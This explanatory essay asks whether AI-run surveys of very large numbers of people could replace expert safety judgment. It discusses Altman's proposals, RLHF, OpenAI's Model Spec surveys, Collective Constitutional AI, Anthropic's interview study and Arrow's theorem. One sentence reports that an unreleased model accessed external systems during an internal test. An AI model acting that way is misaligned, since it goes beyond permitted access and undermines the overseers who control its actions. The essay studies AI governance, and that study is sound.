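# Can AI Surveys of Billions of People Replace Expert Safety Judgment?

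## The proposal to ask everyone, and the expert work it would replace

Mass preference elicitation means asking very large numbers of people, through AI interviews, surveys or ratings, what they want from an AI system. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has suggested several times since 2023 that developers use it to decide how AI should behave. Small groups of company staff and outside specialists now make most of these decisions. Some of them also exercise expert safety judgment, which means testing what a model can do and tends to do, estimating the harm that could follow, and advising whether the risk is acceptable. At the TED conference on 11 April 2025, Altman presented his idea as an alternative to a meeting of experts.

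Chris Anderson, the head of TED, interviewed Sam Altman on stage. According to The Singju Post's transcript, Anderson asked whether Altman would attend a small summit of "the best ethicists, technologists" and leaders of AI companies to work out safety lines for the whole world. Altman replied that he was "much more interested in what our hundreds of millions of users want" and that small elite summits had decided too much in the past. He said AI can talk to everybody on earth, so developers can now learn "the collective value preference of what everybody wants" and need not leave the decisions to people "blessed by society to sit in a room".

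Anderson objected that the actions of hundreds of millions of people have often had unintended consequences, and that those people do not necessarily see where the next step leads. Altman's first answer, garbled in the transcript, seems to have been that the actions of a hundred people in a room have often had such consequences too. He then said he hoped AI could "help us be wiser". He imagined a person telling an AI that they want X. The AI accepts that the choice is theirs, but asks whether they have considered someone else's perspective or the effect on other people.

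In a thought experiment from a 2023 essay in The New Atlantis, an American journal of technology and society, Thomas Newcomen calls a summit in 1712 to decide the uses of his new steam engine. Monarchs and a representative sample of peasants attend. According to the essay, nobody there, including Newcomen, could have foreseen much of the industrial revolution, because people deliberate badly about problems they have not yet met. Experts have the same difficulty as crowds, but they can at least test the machine in front of them.

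The hope that AI will make people wiser is harder to assess. An AI interviewer that brings up another person's point of view may well improve an answer about values. But it can pass on only what somebody already knows, so it can't reveal what a new model can do if nobody has found out. Accidental persuasion is also an obvious risk when an AI asks a billion people about their values and prompts each of them to think again. In October 2025, Altman explained to the economist Tyler Cowen why accidental persuasion by AI worries him more than an intentional takeover, according to the summary of the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*.

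### From a governing board to a conversation with everyone

Altman's earlier plans were more conventional. According to The New Atlantis, in 2016 he wanted a way for "wide swaths of the world" to elect representatives to a governance board for AI. In a 2023 television interview, he described governments and trusted international institutions writing a document for developers to follow, including a list of very dangerous things the system should never touch.

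By November 2023, the proposal no longer included the institutions. *Inside OpenAI's Plan to Make AI More 'Democratic'* (Perrigo, 2024) describes a discussion about which rules should govern the behavior of OpenAI's systems, in which Altman spoke of "mass-scale direct democracy" and said that AI can "just chat with everybody and get their actual preferences".

A year later, Altman described the conversation itself in an interview at Harvard Business School. *Sam Altman has an idea to get AI to 'love humanity'* (Confino, 2024) reports his thought experiment, in which an AI spends a couple of hours talking with you about your value system, does the same with everybody else, and then admits that it cannot make everybody happy all the time. Before that admission, somebody has to choose a method of aggregation, meaning a rule that turns many people's answers into one result, such as a majority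 vote or an average, but Altman did not choose one.

He came a little closer in September 2025, in a conversation with the broadcaster Tucker Carlson (transcribed in Scraps from the Loft's *The Altman-Carlson Interview*). He said ChatGPT should reflect a "weighted average or whatever" of humanity's moral view. Carlson asked whether he would then be comfortable with an AI that was as opposed to gay marriage as most Africans are. Altman replied, without defending the average, that individual users should be free to hold such a view and that the AI should not tell them they are wrong or immoral. This is a different policy, which lets each user keep their own values and requires no common answer.

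Letting users choose their own settings may be good enough for opinions about marriage, but it fails when one user's choice endangers other people. Altman himself gave the example of a person who wants to learn about synthesizing novel viruses, perhaps out of innocent curiosity. A vaccine researcher needs good answers to detailed questions about virology, but someone who wants to cause harm could use the same answers, and an epidemic would also endanger people who had chosen stricter settings.

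### How people's answers would reach the model

Deciding how a model should treat the virologist and the poisoner is part of value specification, which means stating what an AI system should aim at and which trade-offs it should make. OpenAI does much of this in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. Altman told Carlson that publishing the spec lets outsiders tell whether a behavior they dislike is a bug or intended. He said the company sets some absolute limits, gives users a good deal of freedom within them, and chooses defaults for when a user hasn't stated a preference. In virology, a limit might forbid help with making a weapon, while a default might be to explain to any student how a virus enters a cell.

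Altman said OpenAI spoke to "hundreds of moral philosophers" when drafting the Spec. The company has also surveyed members of the public about it and changed rules after users showed that a ban was blocking something valuable. But in the end, Altman said, the company "had to like make some decisions", and he named himself and the board as the ones who can overrule them.

A written rule affects a model's behavior only once the model is trained to follow it. One common training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which scores any answer. The usual formula converts the gap between two scores into the predicted chance that a person would prefer the higher-scoring answer. That chance is 50 percent when the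 scores are equal and about 73 percent when they differ by one point. The developers then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher. RLHF is therefore a form of preference elicitation already in use, with the reward model as its aggregation rule, though the raters are not a representative sample of humanity.

Altman has some reason for confidence in this method. In May 2024 he spoke of "surprisingly good progress" in aligning a system to a set of values, as MIT News reported, and at Harvard he said that if people can articulate what they want in a range of cases, developers can probably get the system to act that way. His claim depends mostly on that condition. A person rating two answers about virology can tell which is clearer, and can sincerely want the model never to help build a weapon. But most raters can't tell whether a paragraph on laboratory technique contains the one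 step an amateur was missing. Their ratings can teach the model what they want, but someone else has to find out which answers would violate it.

### What the experts do

Expert safety judgment consists of three tasks: measuring, estimating and accepting. The same people often do all three in one review, which makes the tasks easy to confuse.

Measuring means finding out both what a model can do and what it tends to do, which can differ. A model may be able to guide a beginner through a dangerous procedure yet refuse nearly every time somebody asks, so testers need to know both how much it could reveal and how easily a determined user could get it to do so. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling severe risks, makes biology and chemistry one of its tracked categories. According to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches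 the threshold OpenAI calls High if it gives novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with what they could do using the tools of 2021. Testers therefore have a specific comparison to make, and its result does not depend on what people want or believe. A model that gave novices this help would reach the threshold even if a billion people believed it was harmless.

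OpenAI had to answer such a question about cybersecurity in August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded from expert assessments and a few days of internal evaluations that it could not rule out critical capabilities in an upcoming model, Astra. After more tests, it had concluded by 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, that the model did meet the Critical threshold. Given the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. ChatGPT's users could not have reported this in an interview because they had never used the model.

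Estimating means working out how likely harm is and how large it would be. For the virology question, this depends on many facts outside the model, such as how many people want to start an epidemic, how many of them would fail anyway for lack of materials or practical skill, and how fast hospitals would notice. There is no long record of AI-assisted epidemics to count from, so the estimates are uncertain and specialists can disagree by large factors. Experts may answer the question badly, but it is still a question of fact, because the chance of harm does not depend on what people would like it to be.

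Accepting a risk means deciding whether it is worth taking. As an invented example, suppose everyone agrees that answering virology questions freely carries a one-in-10,000 chance each year of an epidemic that kills a million people, but also speeds up medical research enough to save 300 lives a year. The expected loss is 100 lives a year (a million divided by 10,000), so on average answering would save more lives than would be lost. A reasonable person could still refuse because they think a society should not gamble with a million deaths at all, or because those who would die never agreed to the risk. No experiment would show that person to be mistaken, because the disagreement is about risk tolerance, which is how high a chance of a given harm a society is willing to accept.

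The third task is only partly a question of value, because the decision also depends on facts. It would change, for example, if most of the 300 lives could be saved by giving detailed answers only to known laboratories. OpenAI moved some way in that direction in May 2026, when it announced Rosalind Biodefense, a program for trusted developers. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* acknowledges that the capabilities that help scientists understand disease also bear on biological security. Conversely, some philosophers argue that factual judgments contain value judgments, for instance about how much evidence is enough.

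Company executives now decide which risks to accept at OpenAI. Under its Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them. A virologist's training would give no special authority over that decision either. In October 2026 Altman told Politico that the world "should accept some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*). He would not trade those benefits for a promise of no hacks, scams or misuse, though he drew the line at a serious loss of control to AI. He was stating a risk tolerance on behalf of everyone, and he did not present it as a survey finding. Checking such claims may be a natural use of his own proposal.

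### Three versions of the claim

How much the proposal threatens expert work depends on how the public's answers are used. In an advisory version, the answers inform experts, who still decide. OpenAI might learn, for example, that most people want frank medical information, and its staff would consider this when writing the rules on virology. In a divided version, the public sets the values and experts test for safety. People decide how much risk of an epidemic they would accept for faster cures, and specialists test whether a given model stays within that limit. In a replacement version, the public's answers replace expert judgment, so if most people want the virology questions answered, the model answers them.

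Taken literally, the exchange at TED supports replacing expert judgment. Anderson asked about safety lines, and Altman said he would rather learn what everybody wants than have a few people in a room "make these decisions". In that sentence, he did not reserve any of the work for specialists.

The rest of the interview makes this reading hard to defend. Altman had already said that very advanced models need external safety testing, so that people "understand when we get close to some of these danger zones". Asked about red lines, he pointed to the preparedness framework, which he said sets out the most important dangers, how OpenAI measures them and how it would reduce them before a release. OpenAI published a revised framework four days later. He is very unlikely to have meant that a poll should replace those measurements. He wanted to learn a "value preference" from the public, which best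 fits the divided version.

Altman's one example of the public correcting the experts is OpenAI's image generator. He said the company had limited it tightly because "the elites in the room" misjudged what people wanted. OpenAI loosened the limits, and he gave as a second reason that "we couldn't point to real world harm." So the public's preference prevailed after someone had looked for harm and found none. The harm in question was offensive pictures, where a mistake is visible and fairly easy to undo. In virology, looking for harm is the difficult part, and a mistake could be permanent. Altman did not propose asking anyone about bioweapons. He told Carlson that helping people build them was not in society's interest and called it an easy case.

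Altman has not said which decisions count as matters of value, who would decide that, or what happens when the public wants something that the testers think is dangerous. It is also unclear whose values he means, since he sometimes refers to OpenAI's users and sometimes to everyone on earth. The difference matters because an epidemic would reach people who have never used ChatGPT. His later remarks emphasize both public control and safety. In August 2026 he called for people to "deeply control the future", in the words of TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'*. Three weeks later, in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), he argued that safety must determine how fast the company moves.

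OpenAI's actions are clearer than Altman's remarks. The public's role in the Model Spec is advisory, because Altman and the board can overrule any rule in it. Meanwhile, the company has been adding experts to its testing. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how, in November 2026, it began letting four outside organizations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Expert safety work has also had failures. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company began rewriting its safety rules in August 2026, after an unreleased model accessed external systems during an internal test.

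## How AI gathers people's values and turns them into rules

In practice, about seven steps separate what people say they value from how an AI behaves. Someone chooses whom to ask and what to ask them. A form or an interviewer collects the answers, people or models sort them, and someone drafts a rule from the result. Company staff then review the rule, and engineers train a model to follow it. Altman omits these steps when he describes people saying what they value and the AI then behaving accordingly.

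A person's answer can change at any step between the interview and the trained model. Suppose a nurse tells an AI interviewer that she wants frank answers to medical questions. A classifier labels her interview "fewer restrictions", and a drafter turns thousands of similar interviews into a rule that the model should answer medical questions in full. A reviewer then adds an exception for dangerous pathogens. When a stranger asks the trained model how to grow a virus, the model has to apply either the rule or the exception, and the nurse never gave an opinion on which it should be. The company could still truthfully say that public input shaped the rule.

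Three attempts show how much depends on these steps. Two involved about a thousand people each and produced written rules. The third involved more than 80,000 people and produced a description of their hopes and worries.

### Voting on a constitution

The oldest of the three is still the most complete because it produced a trained model. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) describe what they believe was the first language model to learn from principles written by members of the public. The researchers came from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization in San Francisco.

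A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who matched the US population in age, gender, income and geography. The researchers excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. This was a reasonable precaution, but it meant that the people who knew least about AI could not vote.

Participants used Polis, a website on which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's short statements and add their own. The researchers asked for rules that an AI chatbot should follow. People in a pilot without examples had often been confused about what to write, so the researchers supplied 21 statements to start with, seven of which came from principles Anthropic already used. Participants added 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 per person. Moderators then cut the list to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements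 and requests they thought a chatbot could not carry out, such as "The AI should report illegal activity".

The next task was aggregation. An algorithm sorted the participants into groups that tended to vote alike, and it found two. For each statement, the researchers then estimated the chance that a member of each group would agree with it, and multiplied the two chances together:

group-aware consensus = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B)

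The score runs from 0 to 1, and multiplying the groups' agreement rates protects the smaller group. Suppose 95 percent of group A and 50 percent of group B like a statement, and group A contains four-fifths of the participants. Overall, 86 percent of people agree, so the statement would easily win a majority vote, but its group-aware score is only 0.475, below the experiment's cutoff of 0.723. To reach that cutoff, a statement equally popular in both groups needed about 85 percent support in each.

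The researchers chose that cutoff to match the length of Anthropic's existing list of principles, which they call the Standard constitution. That list contained 95 distinct ideas, so they took the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 as well, partly because they feared that a document of a very different length might upset the training. They acknowledge that other cutoffs were possible. A looser one would have let in more of the statements that divided people, and the choice of rule matters most for those statements.

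Most statements did not divide people much. The median group-aware score was 0.70, and Huang and colleagues conclude that participants generally agreed about how a chatbot should behave. Some of that agreement probably comes from the format, because it is hard to vote against a statement like "AI should be respectful", and participants don't have to say what respect requires when a user asks for something dangerous.

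The researchers reworded each statement as an instruction for training, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They then used Constitutional AI, in which a model compares possible answers and picks the one that better fits a written principle. These choices largely replace the human ratings used in RLHF. The researchers trained one model on the Public constitution and another on the Standard one, and kept everything else the same.

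About half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and more often described good behavior than bad. The resulting models did equally well on language and mathematics tests. On a test for social stereotypes, the Public model showed less bias in all nine categories, including disability, age and religion. It was also more likely to answer contested factual questions. For example, it explained the evidence that the moon landing was real when asked whether it was faked, while the Standard model declined to answer.

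The Public model's answers to opinion-poll questions matched Americans' answers less well than the Standard model's did, by two to three percentage points for every political group. The researchers think this is because the Public model declined to take a side more often. People who write rules for an AI apparently do not always want it to share their opinions. A ChatGPT that reflects a weighted average of humanity's moral view, which is Altman's idea, can therefore differ from one that behaves as people say it should.

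The safety result is less encouraging, though the difference is small. Human raters compared the models' answers for harmlessness, and the Standard model scored 22 points higher on the Elo rating scale, which means it would win about 53 of every 100 comparisons. The difference is barely statistically significant, and the paper's abstract describes the two models as equivalent. The researchers also had no direct way to measure how closely either model followed its constitution.

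Even if the model had followed its constitution perfectly, the virology question would have remained unresolved. The Public constitution includes a principle, adapted from Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, that the model should choose the response least likely to injure a human being. Almost everyone can support that, but neither their votes nor ordinary raters' choices can show which laboratory details are dangerous. More recently, *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) sought better principles by proposing to derive constitutions from people's reasons and values. People's reasons for wanting a rule would help a model apply it to new cases, but they wouldn't supply the missing laboratory knowledge.

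### Ranking answers against the Model Spec

OpenAI started from a rulebook it had already written, the Model Spec. In February 2025, it reported that pilot studies with around 1,000 people had informed some changes to the Model Spec, but said the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), published that August, describes a fuller process.

OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to read English but could explain their choices in their native language. They saw between five and 20 prompts from imaginary users, which OpenAI had picked because the ideal answer was a matter of opinion. One prompt asked whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. For each prompt, participants ranked four possible answers, gave their reasons, and rated or wrote criteria for a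 good answer, all without having read the Spec.

To compare these rankings with the Spec, OpenAI built the Model Spec Ranker, a reasoning model that ranked the same four answers according to the Spec's text. On average, people's rankings agreed with the model's about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

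The 80 percent figure is weaker evidence of endorsement than it may seem. If OpenAI counted agreement pair by pair, as its researchers did in a later study, random rankings would have scored 50 percent. The ranker also had earlier training on human preferences, which OpenAI acknowledges probably influenced how it read the Spec, so it may have agreed with the participants partly because it had learned what people like. And the figure covers only prompts that OpenAI selected, so it doesn't show 80 percent approval of the Spec.

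OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into new rules. In the automated version, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed changes to the Spec, and kept those that brought the ranker's judgments closer to the crowd's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, then a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated version missed. In one conversation, for example, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to recognize an indirect sign of suicidal intent. But a researcher cannot read a billion interviews, so if Altman's conversation with everyone ever takes place, models will have to do most of this drafting, including the inferences that the researcher handled better here.

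OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, weighing them against considerations the participants had never seen. These included its safety policy, whether a model could reliably infer a user's intent, and risks "not directly observable within our dataset". Its main example of such a risk is that a permissive rule might enable mass manipulation.

According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the survey, many participants wanted the model to write political content tailored to particular people or groups. OpenAI refused because of the risk of large-scale, individualized political targeting, but clarified that the model may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic or candidate. A large share of participants also supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI already intended to allow this in principle, but put it off until it had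 done more work on safeguards.

Ranking answers one at a time can't reveal harm that appears only when many uses add up, and political content is a clear example. Suppose a participant reads a persuasive letter to a farmer about water rights and finds it well written and helpful. That judgment may be sound for that letter, but a rule that permits it also permits a campaign to send ten million different letters, each built around what the campaign knows of the recipient's fears. OpenAI notes that participants judged behaviors in isolation, without weighing one principle against another, and says that more consequential changes would need more deliberation and expert input.

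One worry about this arrangement is that a company that can overrule the public by pointing to risks outside the data can do so whenever it likes. OpenAI's refusals in this survey seem well founded, and it gave reasons for them, but the public had no way to appeal. OpenAI also did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

The public also has less influence over rules with higher stakes. OpenAI said it was less likely to adopt a change the higher the rule's authority. Its absolute limits have the highest authority and, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), mostly forbid behavior that could contribute to catastrophe or physical harm, break the law, or undermine the order in which the model obeys instructions. Defaults, which users can already change by asking, rank lower. Public input therefore has the most influence on defaults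 and the least on rules such as those about bioweapons. This is a defensible way to protect people from a mistaken majority, but it falls far short of letting everyone set the safety limits.

Agreement among participants can also hide a lot of disagreement. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) used the same survey to assemble about 15,000 criteria for what a good answer to each of 986 prompts should do or avoid. They published a full version and a core version, which keeps at most four popular and compatible criteria per prompt. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. In the full version, one criterion is to include relevant Islamic context and another is to avoid religious commentary. The core version contains neither, so a model trained on it alone would get no indication that anyone had wanted the context. Hitzig and colleagues warn that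 the core version often reflects the dominant perspectives among participants.

### The survey and the October 2026 Model Spec

OpenAI said in August 2025 that the adopted changes would appear in the next release of the Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which OpenAI published on 29 October 2026, reorganizes the whole document, grouping its guidance under five values: being faithful to what people intend, minimizing harm, being honest and transparent, supporting people's agency, and acting with care.

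The survey's influence on this version is difficult to trace. Neither Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) nor Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) links any of the changes to the survey. The Spec still includes some of what participants liked, such as having the model approach questions objectively unless a user or developer explicitly asks for a particular perspective. But objectivity was already in the Spec when participants endorsed it, so its inclusion now is little evidence of their influence.

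The parts of the Spec that matter most for safety have changed little. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the old and new texts and finds the same red lines and essentially the same order of authority. However, users can now override the instruction to control and communicate side effects, which used to be at the highest level of authority. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI policy closely, regretted this change, though when he consulted an AI model, its answer was that the change would make no practical difference. Public opinion on the change would be interesting but hard to interpret, because people would need to know how AI agents cause side effects before they could say how much control they wanted.

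OpenAI's staff still write the Spec. According to the company, anyone who works there can propose a change, and people from many departments approve the final version. They also draw on feedback forms, public criticism and surveys. Constantin reports that OpenAI is now asking the public where they disagree with the new balance. This may bring in good objections, but mostly from people who already follow the subject.

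Even if the public wrote a rule and OpenAI adopted it word for word, the rule would not fully determine what the model does. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI admitted its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. In March, OpenAI had explained that training can lag behind the text, can accidentally teach behavior that conflicts with it, and can't cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in a new setting. Detecting this requires testing the model, and another survey about the rule would not help.

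### What 80,508 Claude users told an AI interviewer

The closest thing so far to Altman's conversation with everyone is a study by a competitor, Anthropic. *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, describes how the company invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to be interviewed by a version of Claude during one week in December 2025. Claude interviewed 80,508 people from 159 countries in 70 languages, and Anthropic believes this was the largest qualitative study ever conducted.

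The interviewer asked everyone a fixed list of questions and adapted its follow-ups to their replies. It asked what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, and whether AI had ever taken a step toward that vision. It then asked whether AI could develop in ways that would go against their vision or values. Other instances of Claude sorted the transcripts. They gave each person one main hope but as many concerns as the person had raised. The most common were these:

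| Main hope | Share | Concern | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing better, more meaningful work | 18.8% | AI is unreliable | 26.7% |
| Personal growth and wellbeing | 13.7% | Jobs and the economy | 22.3% |
| Help with managing life | 13.5% | Loss of human autonomy | 21.9% |
| More free time | 11.1% | Decline of people's own thinking | 16.3% |
| Financial independence | 9.7% | Lack of laws and oversight | 14.7% |
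| Solving society's problems | 9.4% | Misinformation | 13.6% |

The interviews collected much that a tick-box survey would have missed. Anthropic found, for example, that people who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it. A developer could use that finding to design an AI companion that encourages people to call their friends. The interviews also revealed experiences that laboratory tests would not have, such as that of a South Korean user who described losing a friend after confiding in Claude when they should have talked to the friend.

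The results are much less useful for safety decisions. Thirteen percent of respondents worried about malicious use, a category that runs from scams to bioweapons, while 11.7 percent worried that AI is too restricted. A developer can't use those two figures to decide how to answer the virologist. The question was open-ended, so the percentages show what came to people's minds. Although 6.7 percent mentioned existential risk, the others don't necessarily think the risk is small. Someone who had just described losing a job to AI might have rated extinction as a serious danger if asked.

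The sample is also far from representative of humanity. Respondents had a Claude account, found it useful enough to keep, and accepted an invitation to talk about it. About 2,000 of them, or roughly 2.5 percent, lived in Sub-Saharan Africa, which has about 15 percent of the world's people. Anthropic found that 67 percent of respondents were positive about AI overall, but acknowledges that active users and early adopters may be unusually enthusiastic. People who avoid chatbots because they distrust them could not take part. The mathematics of combining answers explains why inviting another million Claude users would not have fixed this.

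Anthropic says the interviews inform how it builds Claude, but its report describes further research and doesn't identify any specific rule that changed. The thousand people who voted on short statements in the earlier experiment affected a model more directly than the 80,508 people interviewed. Statements are easy to turn into rules because participants have already drafted them. An hour of conversation about someone's family and work contains much more detail, but someone else has to decide what rule, if any, it implies.

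### When the interviewer shapes the answer

People often adjust what they say to suit whoever is asking. In Anthropic's study, Claude asked the questions, wrote the follow-ups, sorted the replies and pulled out representative quotations, which staff then reviewed. The conversation was partly about whether AI had been useful, and 81 percent of respondents said it had taken a step toward what they wanted. Some of them may have said so to be polite to Claude. However, several respondents valued AI because it did not judge them, and they may have told Claude things they would have kept from a human interviewer.

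The follow-up questions affected people's answers. Many people began by talking about productivity, then turned to life outside work when the interviewer asked what they hoped productivity would give them. In Anthropic's words, automating emails "became, in actuality, a desire to spend more time with family". The question may have uncovered a deeper wish, but it also invites people to give a nobler reason than the one they started with, since few would reply that they just want to answer emails faster. Each person was counted under only one main hope, so a single follow-up could move someone from "better work" to "more free time".

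The order of the questions may also have affected the answers. The interviewer asked about hopes first and then about developments that would conflict with them. Anthropic concedes that this could have encouraged people to dwell on the positive and to describe tensions between their hopes and fears. The company argues that the format cannot explain everything, because the link between hope and fear was much stronger on some subjects than on others. This is a fair defense of the tensions it found, but a weaker defense of the overall level of optimism, because asking about hopes first could have raised optimism on every subject.

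A Japanese student in the study felt that Claude was the one drawing the line between the two of them, and added that "even what I just said" did not feel like their own opinion. If people already form their views with an AI's help, even a neutral interview cannot recover what they would have thought without it.

A company could measure part of this effect by randomly assigning volunteers to its own AI, a competitor's AI, a human interviewer or a written form, and asking them all the same questions. With 10,000 people in each group, it could detect a difference of about 1.5 percentage points in any answer. An outside organization should run the experiment, because the company has a commercial interest in the result. Publishing the data also helps. OpenAI released its survey responses and Huang and colleagues released their votes, so outsiders can redo the analysis, though they can't find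 out how people would have answered other questions.

Surveys without an interviewer have a similar problem, since people can choose only from the answers they are given. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, which introduced a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in five countries, shows that the usual candidate answers are too similar to reveal the main ways people's values differ. Someone who wants a religious answer and someone who wants a secular one may both pick the clearest of four secular answers, and a reward model would then treat them as agreeing. The researchers found that simple changes to the prompts made the candidates more varied, which greatly improved what a model could learn about such differences.

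A script can restrain an AI interviewer. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) used an AI that interviewed people by voice for 45 minutes about their lives and about policies on wages and hiring. It could ask follow-ups but had to work through predefined questions, which limited its opportunities to offer opinions. The interviewer Altman imagined at TED would instead ask people whether they had considered other perspectives, so changing some answers would be part of its purpose. Organized group discussions also aim to change minds, but participants can hear and question several sides.

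### When a model answers for people

If each of eight billion people talked to an AI for two hours, as in Altman's thought experiment, the interviews would take 16 billion hours of respondents' time, and the company would need to repeat some of them whenever a new question came up. Interviewing people once and using a model to predict the rest of their answers would take much less time.

Fulay and colleagues built a small system of this kind. A model read each person's interview, picked out the passages relevant to a policy proposal, and estimated the person's support for it from 0 to 100. Participants could see where the model had placed them and everyone else, and listen to clips of other people describing their experiences. They could also press a button to say they disagreed with their own placement.

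In a randomized experiment with 181 people, those who explored this display trusted the process more and found it more legitimate, even though all participants encountered decisions that went against their stated preferences. The result is promising for anyone who wants losers to accept a vote, but it should also make developers cautious, because the experiment measured how people felt about the process, and a display with inaccurate predictions might have reassured them just as well. The button for correcting a prediction is therefore important, but it works only if the real person is there to press it.

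OpenAI's survey already relied on a limited form of prediction. When a researcher proposed a new rule, a model read participants' explanations of their rankings and judged whether those explanations supported the rule, which the participants had never seen. A participant who explained why she disliked one sarcastic reply could therefore be counted as supporting a general rule about tone. OpenAI acknowledges that it could get the true answer only by going back and asking people about the change and its effects.

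The follow-up by Hitzig and colleagues gives some idea of how accurate such inferences are. They used the criteria from the survey to score new answers to 140 of the prompts, and asked 982 people to rank those answers. When two answers had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking on about three-quarters of the pairs. People disagree with one another, so no single score could have predicted everyone's choices. But this means that replacing respondents with predictions can recover the average fairly well and still be wrong about a large share of individuals, and it could easily miss the concerns of a minority with unusual reasons for them.

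These tests also covered familiar kinds of questions. People have had years to form opinions about the minimum wage, and their past statements are good clues to what they will say next. Far fewer have a settled view on how much risk of an engineered epidemic they would accept in exchange for faster cures. A model asked to predict the answer of someone without a settled view would have to invent part of it, and might sound just as confident.

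Mowshowitz quotes a sensible principle from OpenAI's rulebook, the October 2026 Spec: the model may help a user reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. OpenAI wrote this for a conversation with one person, who can object if the model guesses wrong. The principle seems even more important when a model predicts the views of a billion people who do not know it has answered for them.

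## What adding more answers can and cannot achieve

A larger survey reduces one kind of error, the kind caused by who happens to be in the sample. If 1,000 people picked at random answer a yes-or-no question, their result is usually within about three percentage points of what the whole population would have said. The margin shrinks to a tenth of a point with a million people and to about three thousandths of a point with a billion, but this extra precision would hardly ever change a decision about an AI model. Larger surveys are more useful for hearing from small groups. A community that makes up one in 1,000 of the population would have about one member in a survey of 1,000 and about 1,000 in a survey of a million, which is enough to learn what they think.

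Adding more answers does not correct for the people a survey never reaches. If only half of humanity were positive about AI, interviewing another million Claude users would make Anthropic's figure of 67 percent more precise without bringing it closer to 50 percent.

The other benefits of adding answers depend on whether the question is about values or facts. Answers about values are difficult to combine because people really do disagree. The danger with factual questions is that a great many people make the same mistake.

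### Majorities that go in a circle

Suppose a company asks everyone on earth to rank three rules for detailed virology questions. The model could answer anybody, answer only known laboratories, or refuse everybody. In this invented example, the world divides into three equal groups:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Answer anybody | Laboratories only | Refuse everybody |
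| Cautious | Laboratories only | Refuse everybody | Answer anybody |
| Equal access | Refuse everybody | Answer anybody | Laboratories only |

The equal-access group would most like nobody to have the information, but would rather share it with everybody than with only a few institutions. Each group's ranking makes sense, yet two-thirds of humanity prefer answering anybody to answering only laboratories, two-thirds prefer answering only laboratories to refusing everybody, and two-thirds prefer refusing everybody to answering anybody. Whichever rule the company adopts, two-thirds of the world would prefer the same alternative. This cycle would be the same with three voters, one from each group, as with eight billion. The company could hold a vote between two rules and then put the winner against the third, but the rule left out of the first vote would always win, so whoever set the order would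 choose the outcome.

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described such cycles in 1785. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. His theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets it out, covers every rule that turns people's rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. Arrow asked for five things:

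- The rule works whatever rankings people happen to have.
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everybody prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.
- The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two, and not on their opinion of a third.

No rule can meet all five conditions. Giving up one of them is often reasonable, so some political scientists go too far when they conclude that "the will of the people" is an incoherent idea. If the equal-access group had put laboratories second, the cycle would have disappeared and the laboratories-only rule would have beaten both others. Everyone would then have judged the rules along a single line from permissive to strict, and majority voting works well in that case (with an odd number of voters, it always yields a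 ranking). The cycle arose because one group cared about fairness as well as strictness. In *A Resolution of the Arrow Impossibility Theorem* (2024), the economist Eric Maskin argues that the last condition is unjustifiably strong and that a modified version removes the impossibility. Having people grade each option instead of ranking them also avoids the theorem, as long as they mean roughly the same thing by "good" and "poor".

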